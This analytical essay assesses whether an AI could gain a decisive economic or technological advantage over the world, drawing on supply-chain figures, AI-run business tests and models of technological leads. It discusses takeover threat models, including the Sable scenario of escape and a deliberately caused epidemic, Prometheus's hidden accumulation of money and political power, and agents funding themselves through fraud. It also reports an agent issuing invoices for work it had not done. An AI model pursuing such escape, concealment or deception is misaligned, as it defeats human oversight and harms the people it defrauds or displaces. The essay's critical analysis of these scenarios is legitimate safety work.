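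Hanson also estimated how little molecular manufacturing would achieve by itself. Manufacturing made up about 15% of the economy, and the equipment for it about 5%. Control over atoms would make only the equipment cheap. Making the rest cheap would also require automating quality control, waste handling and recovery from errors, which would take much better AI than anyone had in 1999. This was a good reason not to expect Drexler's factories soon. It matters much less for an AI that is already good enough to threaten the world, because such an AI could do this automation itself.

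His historical point holds up better, with one exception. An isolated region lost both goods and ideas, whereas an AI could stop selling its inventions and still read everyone else's. A commenter on Hanson's 2008 post made this point, citing Google as a company that takes from the rest of the world but keeps many of its best tools private. Keeping tools private means losing revenue, as with Hanson's UberTool, but a rich company can afford that. Hanson granted that a high degree of autarky was physically possible, and argued only that its costs would outweigh its benefits. An AI that expected people to try to switch it off might accept slower growth, and let others gain on it, in order to be harder to stop, much as countries pay to grow their own food for safety.

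J. Storrs Hall looked at the same choice from the AI's side in *Singularity, part 3*, a 2009 essay for the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. He estimated from the American population that about 30,000 people were improving AI, though he noted that this left out many researchers abroad. He assumed that together they made progress at the pace of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every year and a half or two. An AI equal to one of those people would contribute 1/30,000 of that progress. By Hall's figures, if it worked only on itself, it would improve by about 0.002% a year and take some 35,000 years to double its ability. If it instead worked as an accountant and spent its salary on new hardware, it would improve about as fast as computers do.

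Hall argued that as the AI got better at making chips, its supplier would get better too, with the help of other AIs. The skill the AI needed before it could profitably leave the market and make its own chips would therefore rise about as fast as the AI improved. He thought this would hold even if research were a hundred times easier than he had assumed.

Hall's numbers depend on starting with an AI equivalent to one person, but a company that trains an AI can run many copies of it. In August 2025, about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were probably running at any one time, according to a footnote in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If each could have done a good researcher's job, OpenAI would have had more than six times as many researchers as Hall counted. This weakens the moving-target argument less than the arithmetic, because OpenAI's rivals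 and chip suppliers can also run copies of capable models. In general, according to the essay *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, self-improvement can lead to a singleton only if it is the fastest way for an AI to improve, and in particular faster than trading with everyone else.

An AI may not always need its trading partners. Trade can benefit even someone who is better at everything, because time spent on one job can't be spent on another. But if an AI could make chips for only slightly more than it pays for them, losing its supplier would do it little harm. Hall's argument gives an AI a good reason to keep trading while it is small, but much less reason to fear a break in trade once it has grown.

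### A worldwide stock of tools

The philosopher Magnus Vinding goes further than Hanson and Hall. He thinks the idea of a brilliant machine outgrowing the world rests on a mistake about where human power comes from. In a passage quoted in Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017), Vinding argues that thirty humans without the knowledge and tools of earlier generations would have about as little control over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) adds that the great leap in ability came between early and modern humans, whose brains had much the same potential. He attributes that leap to language and accumulated technology, and expects anyone who attributes it to the individual brain to overrate what a better brain in one machine could do.

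Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, asks what would happen if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would drive no faster, and power stations would produce no more energy. Many machines already run at 15% to 40% of the highest efficiency physics allows, so even geniuses couldn't double their efficiency more than a couple of times. They could build more machines, but only with the machines and energy they already had. *When Machines Improve Machines*, an extract from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, uses the example of Intel, which he takes from the writer and software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses its chips to design better chips, so it is a self-improving system with superhuman abilities, yet its growth slowed as it got bigger. Vinding thinks a millionfold increase in programmers would soon run into shortages of hardware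 and energy, and that the task would then be to advance the whole economy.

The chimpanzee comparison is somewhat weaker than it used to be, because a language model learns a large part of what is in the world's libraries during training, while thirty people in a forest have no access to them. Vadim Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point in a comment under Sotala's post, saying that an AI wouldn't start from scratch because it would have humanity's accumulated knowledge. It would still need the machines themselves and the knowledge that was never written down.

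Vinding's argument relies heavily on this unwritten knowledge, usually called *tacit knowledge*, an idea that goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. People learn by trial and error how to turn the right knobs on an oil rig or read a stranger's face, and often can't explain what they have learned. If the economy depends on such knowledge, as Vinding argues, then an AI has to work with the people who have it in order to expand production.

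Sotala found this the most eloquent version of the case against a lone AI, but thought it was already becoming outdated in 2017. He argued that tacit knowledge is mostly pattern recognition, which machines had become good at. Computers could already recognise faces better than people. DeepMind's software had improved the power efficiency of Google's data centres by 15%, even though engineers had already tuned them carefully. Machine learning needed a lot of data, typically ten million labelled examples to match human performance, but companies had good reason to collect it. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said that the software could identify gaps in its data and might recommend adding sensors.

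Companies can also redesign work so that it no longer requires the old know-how. Sotala's example was Amazon, whose warehouses store goods in an order that makes little sense to people and use software to direct workers around. He expected that after several decades of such changes, little essential knowledge would exist only in people's heads.

Sotala was right about perception, but too hopeful about some of the physical work. He wrote that Foxconn, which assembles phones, was fully automating its factories and that Uber wanted to replace its drivers. Foxconn still employs hundreds of thousands of people, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, though other companies' driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. His reply also depends on factory owners installing the sensors and sharing the data. An AI could learn to run an economy that way, but it would be a supplier to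 that economy while it learned. Sotala concluded that AIs might do best by trading with people at first, and might later trade mainly with one another.

One of his readers pointed out that manufacturing, transport and many physical experiments are slow, a problem that better pattern recognition doesn't solve. The reader thought this ruled out a takeoff in minutes or days and might make one take decades.

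### Using the civilisation that already exists

In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, part of the supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that an AI could become dangerous without first building its own economy. They reason that computers tend to go quickly from doing something at all to doing it on a huge scale. A human takes about two decades to raise and train, but a company can copy a trained AI onto every suitable computer it has. So once an AI exists that could take over if it had a million copies, they expect an AI like that to have a million copies soon afterward.

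They think that the AI could use our factories and mines. It would take control of industrial machines and use existing robots to build better robot factories, or order what it needed from DNA laboratories, until it could support itself. They point out that humans went from walking naked on the savannah to a technological civilisation without being especially clever, and an AI would start with an industrial base.

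This is a good answer to the demand that an AI must first reproduce civilisation from nothing. The savannah example is more awkward for this argument. It is also Vinding's favourite story, because the progress it describes took tens of thousands of years and a very large number of people. An AI that hijacked a factory would still depend on people to deliver materials and fix worn parts until it had enough robots to do that work.

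The book's main scenario is partly about how an AI might get through that period. A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which escapes its control. In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the scenario isn't a prediction, and in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they explain that they chose an especially slow and understandable path. Sable can't get rid of people early on, because they run the power stations and the chip plants. According to SuperSummary's guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable then causes an epidemic, and the resulting shortage of workers removes the resistance to automation. Factories make human-shaped robots to fill the empty jobs, and the economy depends less and less on human labour.

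The plan's economics are partly sound. When workers are scarce, wages rise, so more robots pay for themselves and fewer people object to them. But the same shortage would hit the engineers who make robots and chips, just when Sable needs much more of both. For the plan to work, the workers lost would have to be mostly ones Sable could already replace. In *silicon leash*, the blogger dnhkng describes another way the plan could backfire. He argues that AI will replace office workers before it replaces chip engineers, and that the unemployed will stop buying things, causing a slump that could ruin the chip industry the AI depends on. Large orders from AI companies might keep chip makers in business through a slump, but those companies also need customers with money.

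### Replacing the chips and the power

Suppose an AI fills a large data centre and uses a gigawatt of power, about the output of a big nuclear reactor. If people cut off its power, it would stop as soon as its backup supplies ran out. Its chips would fail much more slowly. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 graphics chips in 2024, it logged about 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days. If all those faults had been permanent, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year at that rate, and half would still have been working after seven years. An AI that planned to break with its suppliers would therefore need its own power at once, but could wait several years for its first new chips.

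Power is also the easier of the two. Solar panels in a sunny place produce on average about a quarter of their rated output, so the AI would need about four gigawatts of panels, or nearly seven million at 600 watts each, plus batteries for the night. Many companies, mostly in China, make panels in highly automated factories. The AI could buy all the panels it needed before it broke with anyone, and they would last for decades. Robots would still have to clean them, replace failed electronics and eventually make new batteries.

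The chip supply chain begins with design, which is mostly software work that an AI might do well on its own. Chip makers then need extremely pure silicon, sliced into polished wafers, along with special gases and light-sensitive chemicals. A few Japanese companies dominate several of these markets. An AI would have to automate mines, chemical plants and the transport between them, each with its own equipment and spare parts.

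The next stage, lithography, is the hardest. A machine uses light to print the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Each has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors from the German company Zeiss and a laser that hits tiny droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. China has had strong reasons to copy these machines since the United States pressed the Netherlands to block their export. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. A very clever AI might need fewer attempts, but it would still have to make the parts and test them.

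The wafers then go through a chip factory, or *fab*, which costs $20 billion to $40 billion by dnhkng's estimate. An advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps over about three months. Much of this is already automated, with vehicles on overhead rails carrying sealed boxes of wafers from machine to machine. People install and repair the machines, and work out why a batch has failed. The unwritten know-how that Vinding describes is easiest to see here. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's leading chip maker, had all its own manuals when it built a fab in Arizona. It still delayed the opening in 2023 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. The finished chips also need memory, which comes mainly from three companies, and other factories to package the two together.

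Finally, the AI would need robots to do all this, and more robots to make those. Hall (2007) noted in *Self-improving AI* that engineers had not built a manufacturing system that could reproduce itself, although every living cell shows that it is possible. The Japanese company Fanuc has come fairly close for part of the process. Its robots build other robots and can run unattended for weeks, but outside suppliers deliver the materials and components. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024. Most of them stay in one place and repeat a few movements. Human-shaped robots were still at an early stage going into 2026. In 2025, for example, the company Figure had some loading sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, a much easier job than servicing a lithography machine in a clean room.

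An AI could begin automating physical work before the robots were ready by directing human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* makes this the first stage of automation, followed by robots and then by fully autonomous factories or nanotechnology. In a chip factory, an AI might watch technicians through cameras, pick up some of their tacit knowledge, and tell new technicians what to do, so that it needed fewer experts. It would still depend on human workers, who could refuse to work.

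dnhkng expects a superintelligent AI to depend on the human chip industry for at least ten to twenty years. That is one blogger's guess, and it seems most plausible for an AI that insists on the best chips. One that settled for the chips of the early 2010s could do without ASML's most advanced machines, at the cost of several times as much electricity for each calculation. It also wouldn't have to reproduce most of what people make. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines a company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other indefinitely even if no human wanted either product. An AI's version would need perhaps thousands of products instead of two, but no food, clothes or films, so Vinding's worldwide stock of tools overstates the task.

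Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, describe a threshold past which coordinated AIs could cut humanity out of the loop. For the chip supply chain, they would reach it when they could make or replace every part, including the parts of the machines that make the parts. Long before then, an AI could control robot factories, solar farms and fabs whose machines it couldn't replace. Its remaining suppliers would have leverage over it, but to use that leverage they would have to agree to stop selling to one of their largest customers.

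## An AI that earns its way up through markets

An AI that needs millions of chips has to pay for them. It could earn the money by selling something, renting more computing power with the profit, and using that power to sell more. It wouldn't need molecular factories or stolen resources. The people it trades with would also gain from each deal, so they would have little reason to stop it early on.

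### The Prometheus story

*The Last Invention of Man* (Nautilus, 2017), an excerpt from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, turns this idea into a detailed story. A secret team called the Omegas, working inside a technology company, builds Prometheus, an AI that is extraordinarily good at programming AI systems. They start it at nine on a Friday morning. By two in the afternoon it has reached its fifth version, and by nightfall the team is ready to make money with it.

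The Omegas begin on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small jobs for pay, such as transcribing recordings. Prometheus can do about half the types of job on offer. The team earns more than two dollars from MTurk for every dollar it spends renting Amazon's computers. Customers pay after about eight hours, so the team's money doubles three times a day, a return of 9% an hour. Within days MTurk is running short of jobs, and the Omegas can't earn more than about $1 million a day without drawing attention.

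They then consider selling computer games, but drop the plan for security reasons, even though they expect it to turn $1 million of computing into $250 million within about a week, a growth rate of 3% an hour. Instead they launch a media company that sells animated series at 49 cents an episode. It takes in $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three months, so its revenue doubles about every 18 days.

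The profits pay engineers in many countries to build what Prometheus describes in research reports, which the engineers think come from colleagues at other sites. Within two years they have made the best computer hardware in the world, which the Omegas keep for Prometheus. Seemingly unrelated companies, which the Omegas own through intermediaries, start selling new batteries, solar panels, drugs and robots.

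The Omegas turn to politics last. They run free news channels at a loss until people trust them more than any others, then use them to promote free trade, lower taxes and smaller armies. They also spend much of their profit on schools, health care and jobs for people whom their companies have put out of work. Parties running on the Omegas' programme win elections in country after country. An alliance of the Omegas' companies ends up with a far larger budget than all governments combined, and it gradually takes over as a world government. The Omegas make the decisions throughout, so it is the AI's owners who dominate, though Prometheus does nearly all the work that makes this possible.

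Tegmark's figures stop when the media company earns $100 million a day, which is less than a twentieth of 1% of world output. It would need about ten more doublings to reach half of world output, which would take six months at 18 days each. But Tegmark has robots replacing most manual workers only "over the years to come", so he evidently expects much slower growth by then. He gives no growth rate for this later stage, when the companies have to build things and compete in every industry at once.

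His one figure for the politics is that the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4% of world income, which he says lets the companies win its support with a modest fraction of their profits. But that 4% was more than $3 trillion in 2017, and doubling those people's incomes would have cost about 90 times the media company's revenue in its third month. Only companies that already earn a large part of the world's income could afford the plan.

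The Omegas avoid the choice between revenue and secrecy that Hanson's UberTool faced. They sell animated films but keep Prometheus, the AI that makes them, and the films don't reveal how to build it. Batteries and drugs are easier to copy, so the Omegas patent them. However, a patent makes the design public and protects it only as far as courts enforce the patent.

The Omegas' profits also depend on nobody else having anything like Prometheus. When language models became good enough to do much of the work on MTurk, they were available to everyone. In 2023, researchers in Lausanne estimated that between a third and a half of the workers on one MTurk writing task were using them. Customers could also skip MTurk and give the job to a chatbot themselves. The gains were spread across many workers and customers, and no single operator is known to have doubled its money three times a day, as the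 Omegas do.

### Renting computers with the proceeds

Prometheus has owners to open bank accounts and hire staff. In 2024 METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, looked at how far AI agents might get if they earned money and bought computing power for themselves. According to a copy of its post on the Longterm Wiki, METR first thought such agents might struggle to earn enough to expand, but then found many areas where even fairly weak agents could earn significant sums. Its example was business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a supplier or manager and asks a firm for a payment. METR estimated that agents capturing 5% of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It found no decisive barrier to agents multiplying until they were equivalent to thousands or even millions of people.

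Rental prices give a rough check on those numbers. In 2025 an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost around $2.50 an hour to rent, or $22,000 a year. Suppose one chip can do the work of one person, though this may be wrong by a factor of ten either way. An income of $200 million a year from this one kind of crime would then pay for about 9,000 human-equivalents. A million would cost $22 billion a year. If 5% of the fraud market is $200 million, the whole market is $4 billion, and even a monopoly on it would cover less than a fifth of that cost. To reach millions, the agents would need much cheaper computing or a large income from ordinary business.

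Even the $200 million is only about two millionths of world output, so an AI that got this far would still need nearly all of the 20 relative doublings to reach parity. Fraud is also a poor business to expand, because banks add checks as losses rise and human criminals can use the same models.

### What happens when an AI runs a business

Since 2025, several companies have given an AI agent a business to run and measured whether it made money. The first widely reported test was Project Vend. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock and set the prices. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost.

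Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models. Anthropic gave Claudius customer records and a web browser, showed it what it had paid for each item, and told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London. Staff still had to deliver the goods, stack the shelves and get the agents out of trouble, such as when the agents were about to agree to a contract on the future price of onions, which a 1958 American law forbids.

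Anthropic had also added a second agent as chief executive, mainly to stop Claudius from giving things away. This agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A single AI could staff a whole company cheaply with its own copies, but they would share blind spots too and might be bad at catching one another's mistakes.

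Simulations make it easier to compare models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model gets $500 and a vending machine to run for one simulated year. It has to find suppliers, haggle with them by email, set prices and pay $2 a day for the site, while some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business. The best model on the leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary of the test, cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. As new models have come out, the record has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, AI would need almost five more years to reach the human figure, though progress may well be faster.

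Turning $500 into $15,515 in a year takes almost five doublings, or growth of 33% a month. The agent couldn't continue at that rate in a second year, because one machine can sell only so many drinks. Once the machine is well stocked, extra money sits in the bank. To keep growing, the agent would have to open more machines, and the best sites would soon be taken.

Agents have done worse in the real world. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) said that none of the company's real-world agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. In April 2026 the company put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with human baristas. The agent obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, but it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and often got the bread order wrong. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge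 of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that by mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that spending was one-off setup costs, and PYMNTS ran a much more favorable headline the same week, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

Andon also gave an agent up to $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. The agent did not schedule any staff for opening day, according to SFist (2026), and by September the shop was losing money and short of customers, judging by Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said that agents do better with simpler operations, according to Fortune (2026). This supports Tegmark's choice of purely digital products for the Omegas' first ventures.

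But agents have struggled with digital businesses too. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven leading models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and none earned anything. One sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and the company voided them. Most of the agents were idle for more than half the time. Running the models cost about $2,800, more than the $2,100 they were given in total, so an AI that had to pay for its own computing would have gone broke within three days.

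The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, came out in December 2026. Three of the strongest public models each started five online businesses of their own devising, with $1,000 per business. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
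| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little, and even turned away paying customers. Fable sold funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reported that every sale came through Google's adverts, and that 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's adverts bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, nearly covering Fable's costs of about $1,710. Those costs exclude the cost of running the model, which Andon didn't publish.

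Three days is a very short time for a new business, and most human founders would have lost money too. The same models do valuable work for firms that already have customers, and AI companies earn billions of dollars by selling that work. The agents seem to be weakest at finding customers and judging what a deal is worth. A better model could fix either weakness, but rival agents would probably improve at about the same time.

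### Why compounding slows down

A return of 10% a month is far below Prometheus's 9% an hour, but it still more than triples an investor's money every year. At that rate, $1 million becomes $1 trillion in 145 months, or about 12 years. Few businesses sustain that rate for even two or three years, because the best opportunities are limited in size.

The MTurk stage of Tegmark's story is an extreme case, because once the Omegas reach $1 million a day, reinvesting in MTurk earns nothing extra. At that rate, earning a trillion dollars would take about 2,700 years. To keep compounding, an AI has to move into new markets, each big enough to matter to an investor of its new size. The table below gives the years needed for each tenfold step if the monthly return stays at 10%, falls by one percentage point at each step, or halves at each step.

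| Step | Constant 10% | Falls by one point | Halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 2.0 | 2.5 | 7.8 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 2.0 | 2.8 | 15.4 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 2.0 | 3.3 | 30.8 |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 2.0 | 3.9 | 61.5 |
| Total | 12.1 | 16.8 | 121 |

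The halving case is less harsh than it may look, because its last return, 0.31% a month or 3.8% a year, is about what an ordinary cautious investor earns. In the middle column, an investor with hundreds of billions of dollars still earns 5% a month. Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, one of the great successes of compounding, gained 19.9% a year from 1965 to 2024, compared with 10.4% for large American companies in general. In early 2024 Buffett told shareholders that because of its size, the company had "no possibility of eye-popping performance".

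Competition also lowers returns. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares how three models did when they ran vending machines alone and at the same location. GPT-6 Sol's average fell from $14,428 to $10,530, Grok 4.7's from $10,537 to $7,930, and Claude Opus 5.5's from $9,235 to $8,094. Together they made 22% less. The competitive results come from only four games. The fall would probably be larger in a market that dozens of similar agents could enter.

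Suppose that an AI starts out gaining 10% a month on the rest of the economy, and that rivals halve this margin every year by adopting similar models. The most the AI can ever gain on the world is then

exp(*gh*/ln 2),

where *g* is the starting margin as a continuous rate (0.0953 a month) and *h* is the time in which the margin halves (12 months). The answer is about 5.2. Even if it went on for ever, the AI would only just quintuple its relative size. To gain a millionfold, it would need a margin that took more than eight years to halve.

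Leads in business skill have been much shorter than that. On Vending-Bench 2, Andon estimates that the best Chinese models trail the best Western ones by about 111 days. If an AI had a market to itself for 111 days and grew by 10% a month, it would end up 42% bigger. If it doubled every 18 days, as the Omegas' media company did, it would end up about 70 times bigger. A short lead is therefore worth little at ordinary growth rates but a great deal at the rate Tegmark imagined. A developer that stayed 111 days ahead for years could also be first into each new market and take the easiest profits. But it would get far this way only if it kept those profits after rivals arrived, for instance because customers found it costly to switch.

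### The patient investor

An AI might also become dominant without being better at business than anyone else, if it saved more. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey concluded that if some people were more patient than others, society would end up divided in two, with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". In 1980 the economist Robert Becker proved a version of this for a simple model economy in which households can't borrow against future wages. In that model, the most patient household owns all the capital in the long run.

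Households add to their savings as long as the return is high enough to make waiting worthwhile, and spend them when it isn't. As capital builds up, its return falls, and the less patient households stop saving one after another. Eventually only the most patient household still holds capital, and everyone else lives on wages.

An AI could be an unusually patient saver. It doesn't grow old or leave its money to heirs who spend it, and apart from its running costs it may have nothing else it wants to buy. Say that it earns 5% a year and reinvests everything, while the wealth of the rest of the world grows by 3% because people spend part of what they earn. The time it needs to reach parity is

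*T* = ln(*N*)/(*r* − *g*),

where *N* is how many times larger the rest of the world is at the start, *r* is the AI's growth rate and *g* is the world's. For an AI that starts at one millionth, this gives 13.8/0.02, or about 690 years. (With interest added once a year instead of continuously, it takes about 718.) One millionth of the world's household wealth is already close to half a billion dollars.

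A wider gap or a larger starting share would shorten the wait:

| Gap in annual growth | Years to parity from one millionth | Years to parity from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 690 | 230 |
| 5 points | 276 | 92 |
| 10 points | 138 | 46 |
| 20 points | 69 | 23 |
| 50 points | 28 | 9 |

An AI that starts with one millionth of the world's wealth would have to outgrow the world by 69 percentage points a year to reach parity within 20 years. Thrift alone can't achieve that, because if everyone earns the same return, a perfect saver outgrows the others only by the part of the return they spend, which is two points in this example. Berkshire beat the market by an average of nearly ten points a year for 60 years, which multiplied its size relative to the market by about 140, but it is still worth only about 0.2% of the world's household wealth.

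A much faster economy would help the patient investor, though. If AI raised the return on capital to 50% a year and the growth of everyone else's wealth to 30%, the gap would be 20 percentage points, and the 690 years would shrink to 69, which is within a human lifetime. But this calculation keeps the return fixed. In Becker's model, the return falls as the patient household buys up more of the capital, so its final gains would take longer.

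The AI would also have to keep its property all that time. A wealth tax of 2% a year on large fortunes would cancel the whole advantage in the 690-year case. Medieval monasteries, also patient owners, accumulated a large part of England's land over several centuries before Henry VIII took it within a few years. An AI that followed the Omegas' plan would try to prevent this by gaining political influence as it got richer, but doing so would make its wealth harder to hide.

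Patience is also easy to copy. If thousands of AIs, pension funds and family trusts all reinvest everything at 5%, they outgrow everyone who spends, but none of them gains on the others. Ramsey's argument is a reason to expect wealth to move towards patient owners as a group. To end up with all of it, one AI would have to be more patient than every other saver or keep earning a higher return.

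## A small group with a modest technological lead

Rivals who copy a leader's methods take away most of what it could gain through trade or investment, but copying takes time. Writing for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that in a fast-changing world, rivals only months behind might be too late. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would improve gradually and that many projects would share in the progress. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, would at some point be able to take over the world.

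### Why three years might count for thirty

Kokotajlo started from Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. He reasoned that if technology changes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

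The German example leaves out supplies. In 1910 an army with thousands of tanks and aircraft would have found no spare parts and too little fuel. A technological lead can also win battles without giving lasting control. In 2001 the United States drove the Taliban, whose weapons came largely from the war of the 1980s, out of Afghanistan's main cities within about two months. The Taliban retook them twenty years later.

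Kokotajlo also had to explain why no country took over the world during the Industrial Revolution. He answered that technological secrets leak out of whole economies. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but Samuel Slater memorised how the machines worked, sailed to America in 1789 and helped build a cotton mill there. An AI project has far fewer people to watch and needs to keep its secrets for only a few years. Even after a leak, rivals need time to use what they have learned. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project, but it still tested its first bomb four years after the Americans did.

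That last comparison understates how easily an AI company could lose its lead to theft. Soviet scientists with stolen designs still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals a trained AI gets the finished product as a set of files and can run it the same day if they have enough suitable chips.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" once AI starts to speed up research. Investors or governments pay their bills, as Google's parent company did for years while DeepMind lost money. The leader starts one year ahead, but spies and leaks cut the lead to six months. Kokotajlo thought six months would by then be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. By his own multiplier, six months would be like only 5 to 50 years, and much of that range falls short of the 30 years he was asking for.

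### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo supported the argument with a toy model in which several projects discover ideas and choose whether to publish or hoard each one. A project can use its own hoard and all published ideas, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones. The leader, the project with the largest hoard, can widen its lead over every other project even though the rest of the world combined discovers far more ideas. This seemed to answer the objection that one project can't out-innovate everyone else combined, because the leader uses everyone else's published ideas as well as its own.

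He later found a mistake in this argument that his commenters had missed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead: the number of ideas the leader has and its rival lacks, and the time the rival needs to get to where the leader is now.

Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains 100 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If progress speeds up tenfold and the rival gains 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas put it less than four months behind. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 ideas that the rival lacks, which would have been a 30-year lead at the old pace. So holding a three-year lead while the world speeds up tenfold is about as hard as it used to be to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one.

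A lead in time survives if every project makes all its own progress. Suppose the leader has 2,000 ideas and the rival has 1,000, and both double their stock every three years. The gap grows from 1,000 to 2,000 and then to 4,000, but the rival is always three years behind. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating one after the other up a motorway ramp. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds ahead also reaches the motorway three seconds ahead.

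But most projects get much of their progress from outside. In Kokotajlo's example, the leader discovers 10% of its new ideas and gets the other 90% from public work. This is like the cars getting most of their acceleration from a strong wind that blows on both. The leader's lead grows slightly when measured in distance but shrinks a great deal when measured in time.

The size of the loss is easy to work out. If the leader makes a fraction *s* of its own progress and its rival has only the public ideas, the leader eventually has 1/(1 − *s*) times as many ideas as the rival. If everyone's stock of ideas doubles every *d* years, the lead in time settles at

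*d* × log₂(1/(1 − *s*)),

whatever it was at the start.

| Share of new ideas the leader discovers itself | Its ideas compared with the rival's | Lead if ideas double every 30 years | Lead if ideas double every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 4.6 years | 5 months |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 15 years | 18 months |
| 50% | 2 times | 30 years | 3 years |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 years | 10 years |

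If ideas doubled every 30 years, as world output has lately, a project would need to make about half of its own progress to get the kind of lead Kokotajlo had in mind. The same would be true in a world that moved ten times faster, so speed by itself doesn't help the leader. In the review, he guessed that a company with 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. Going by the table, 30% would give it only about half the lead he originally asked for. The table also overstates the lead, since real rivals do research of their own and sometimes rediscover what the leader is hiding.

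People who think a short lead could be decisive usually assume that the leader makes nearly all of its own progress. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, because it could be the difference between roughly human-level systems and far superhuman ones. That is plausible if one company's AIs do most of the world's AI research, but not if they rely mainly on research published by others.

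A reader of the review suggested that speed might still favour the leader, because spying and gossip depend on people, who won't become ten times faster. If secrets leak at the old rate while ideas arrive ten times as fast, a larger share of the leader's ideas will stay private. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help, and thought a decisive advantage was more likely than in earlier economic accelerations, but he wasn't sure it would be enough to offset the automatic loss of time. The front-runner might also lengthen its lead by attracting talent and investment, learning from its many users, and lobbying for rules that make it harder for new firms to enter.

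### Could a company do it, or only a country?

Christiano thought that a company that hoarded its ideas would fail because, like Hanson's UberTool, it would have to choose between revenue and secrecy. Rich investors might cover its losses for a while, but if AI makes the economy boom, anyone who stays out of the boom will be relatively poor within a few years. Christiano also pointed out that a project with more computing power than all its rivals together would already account for a large part of the world's spending.

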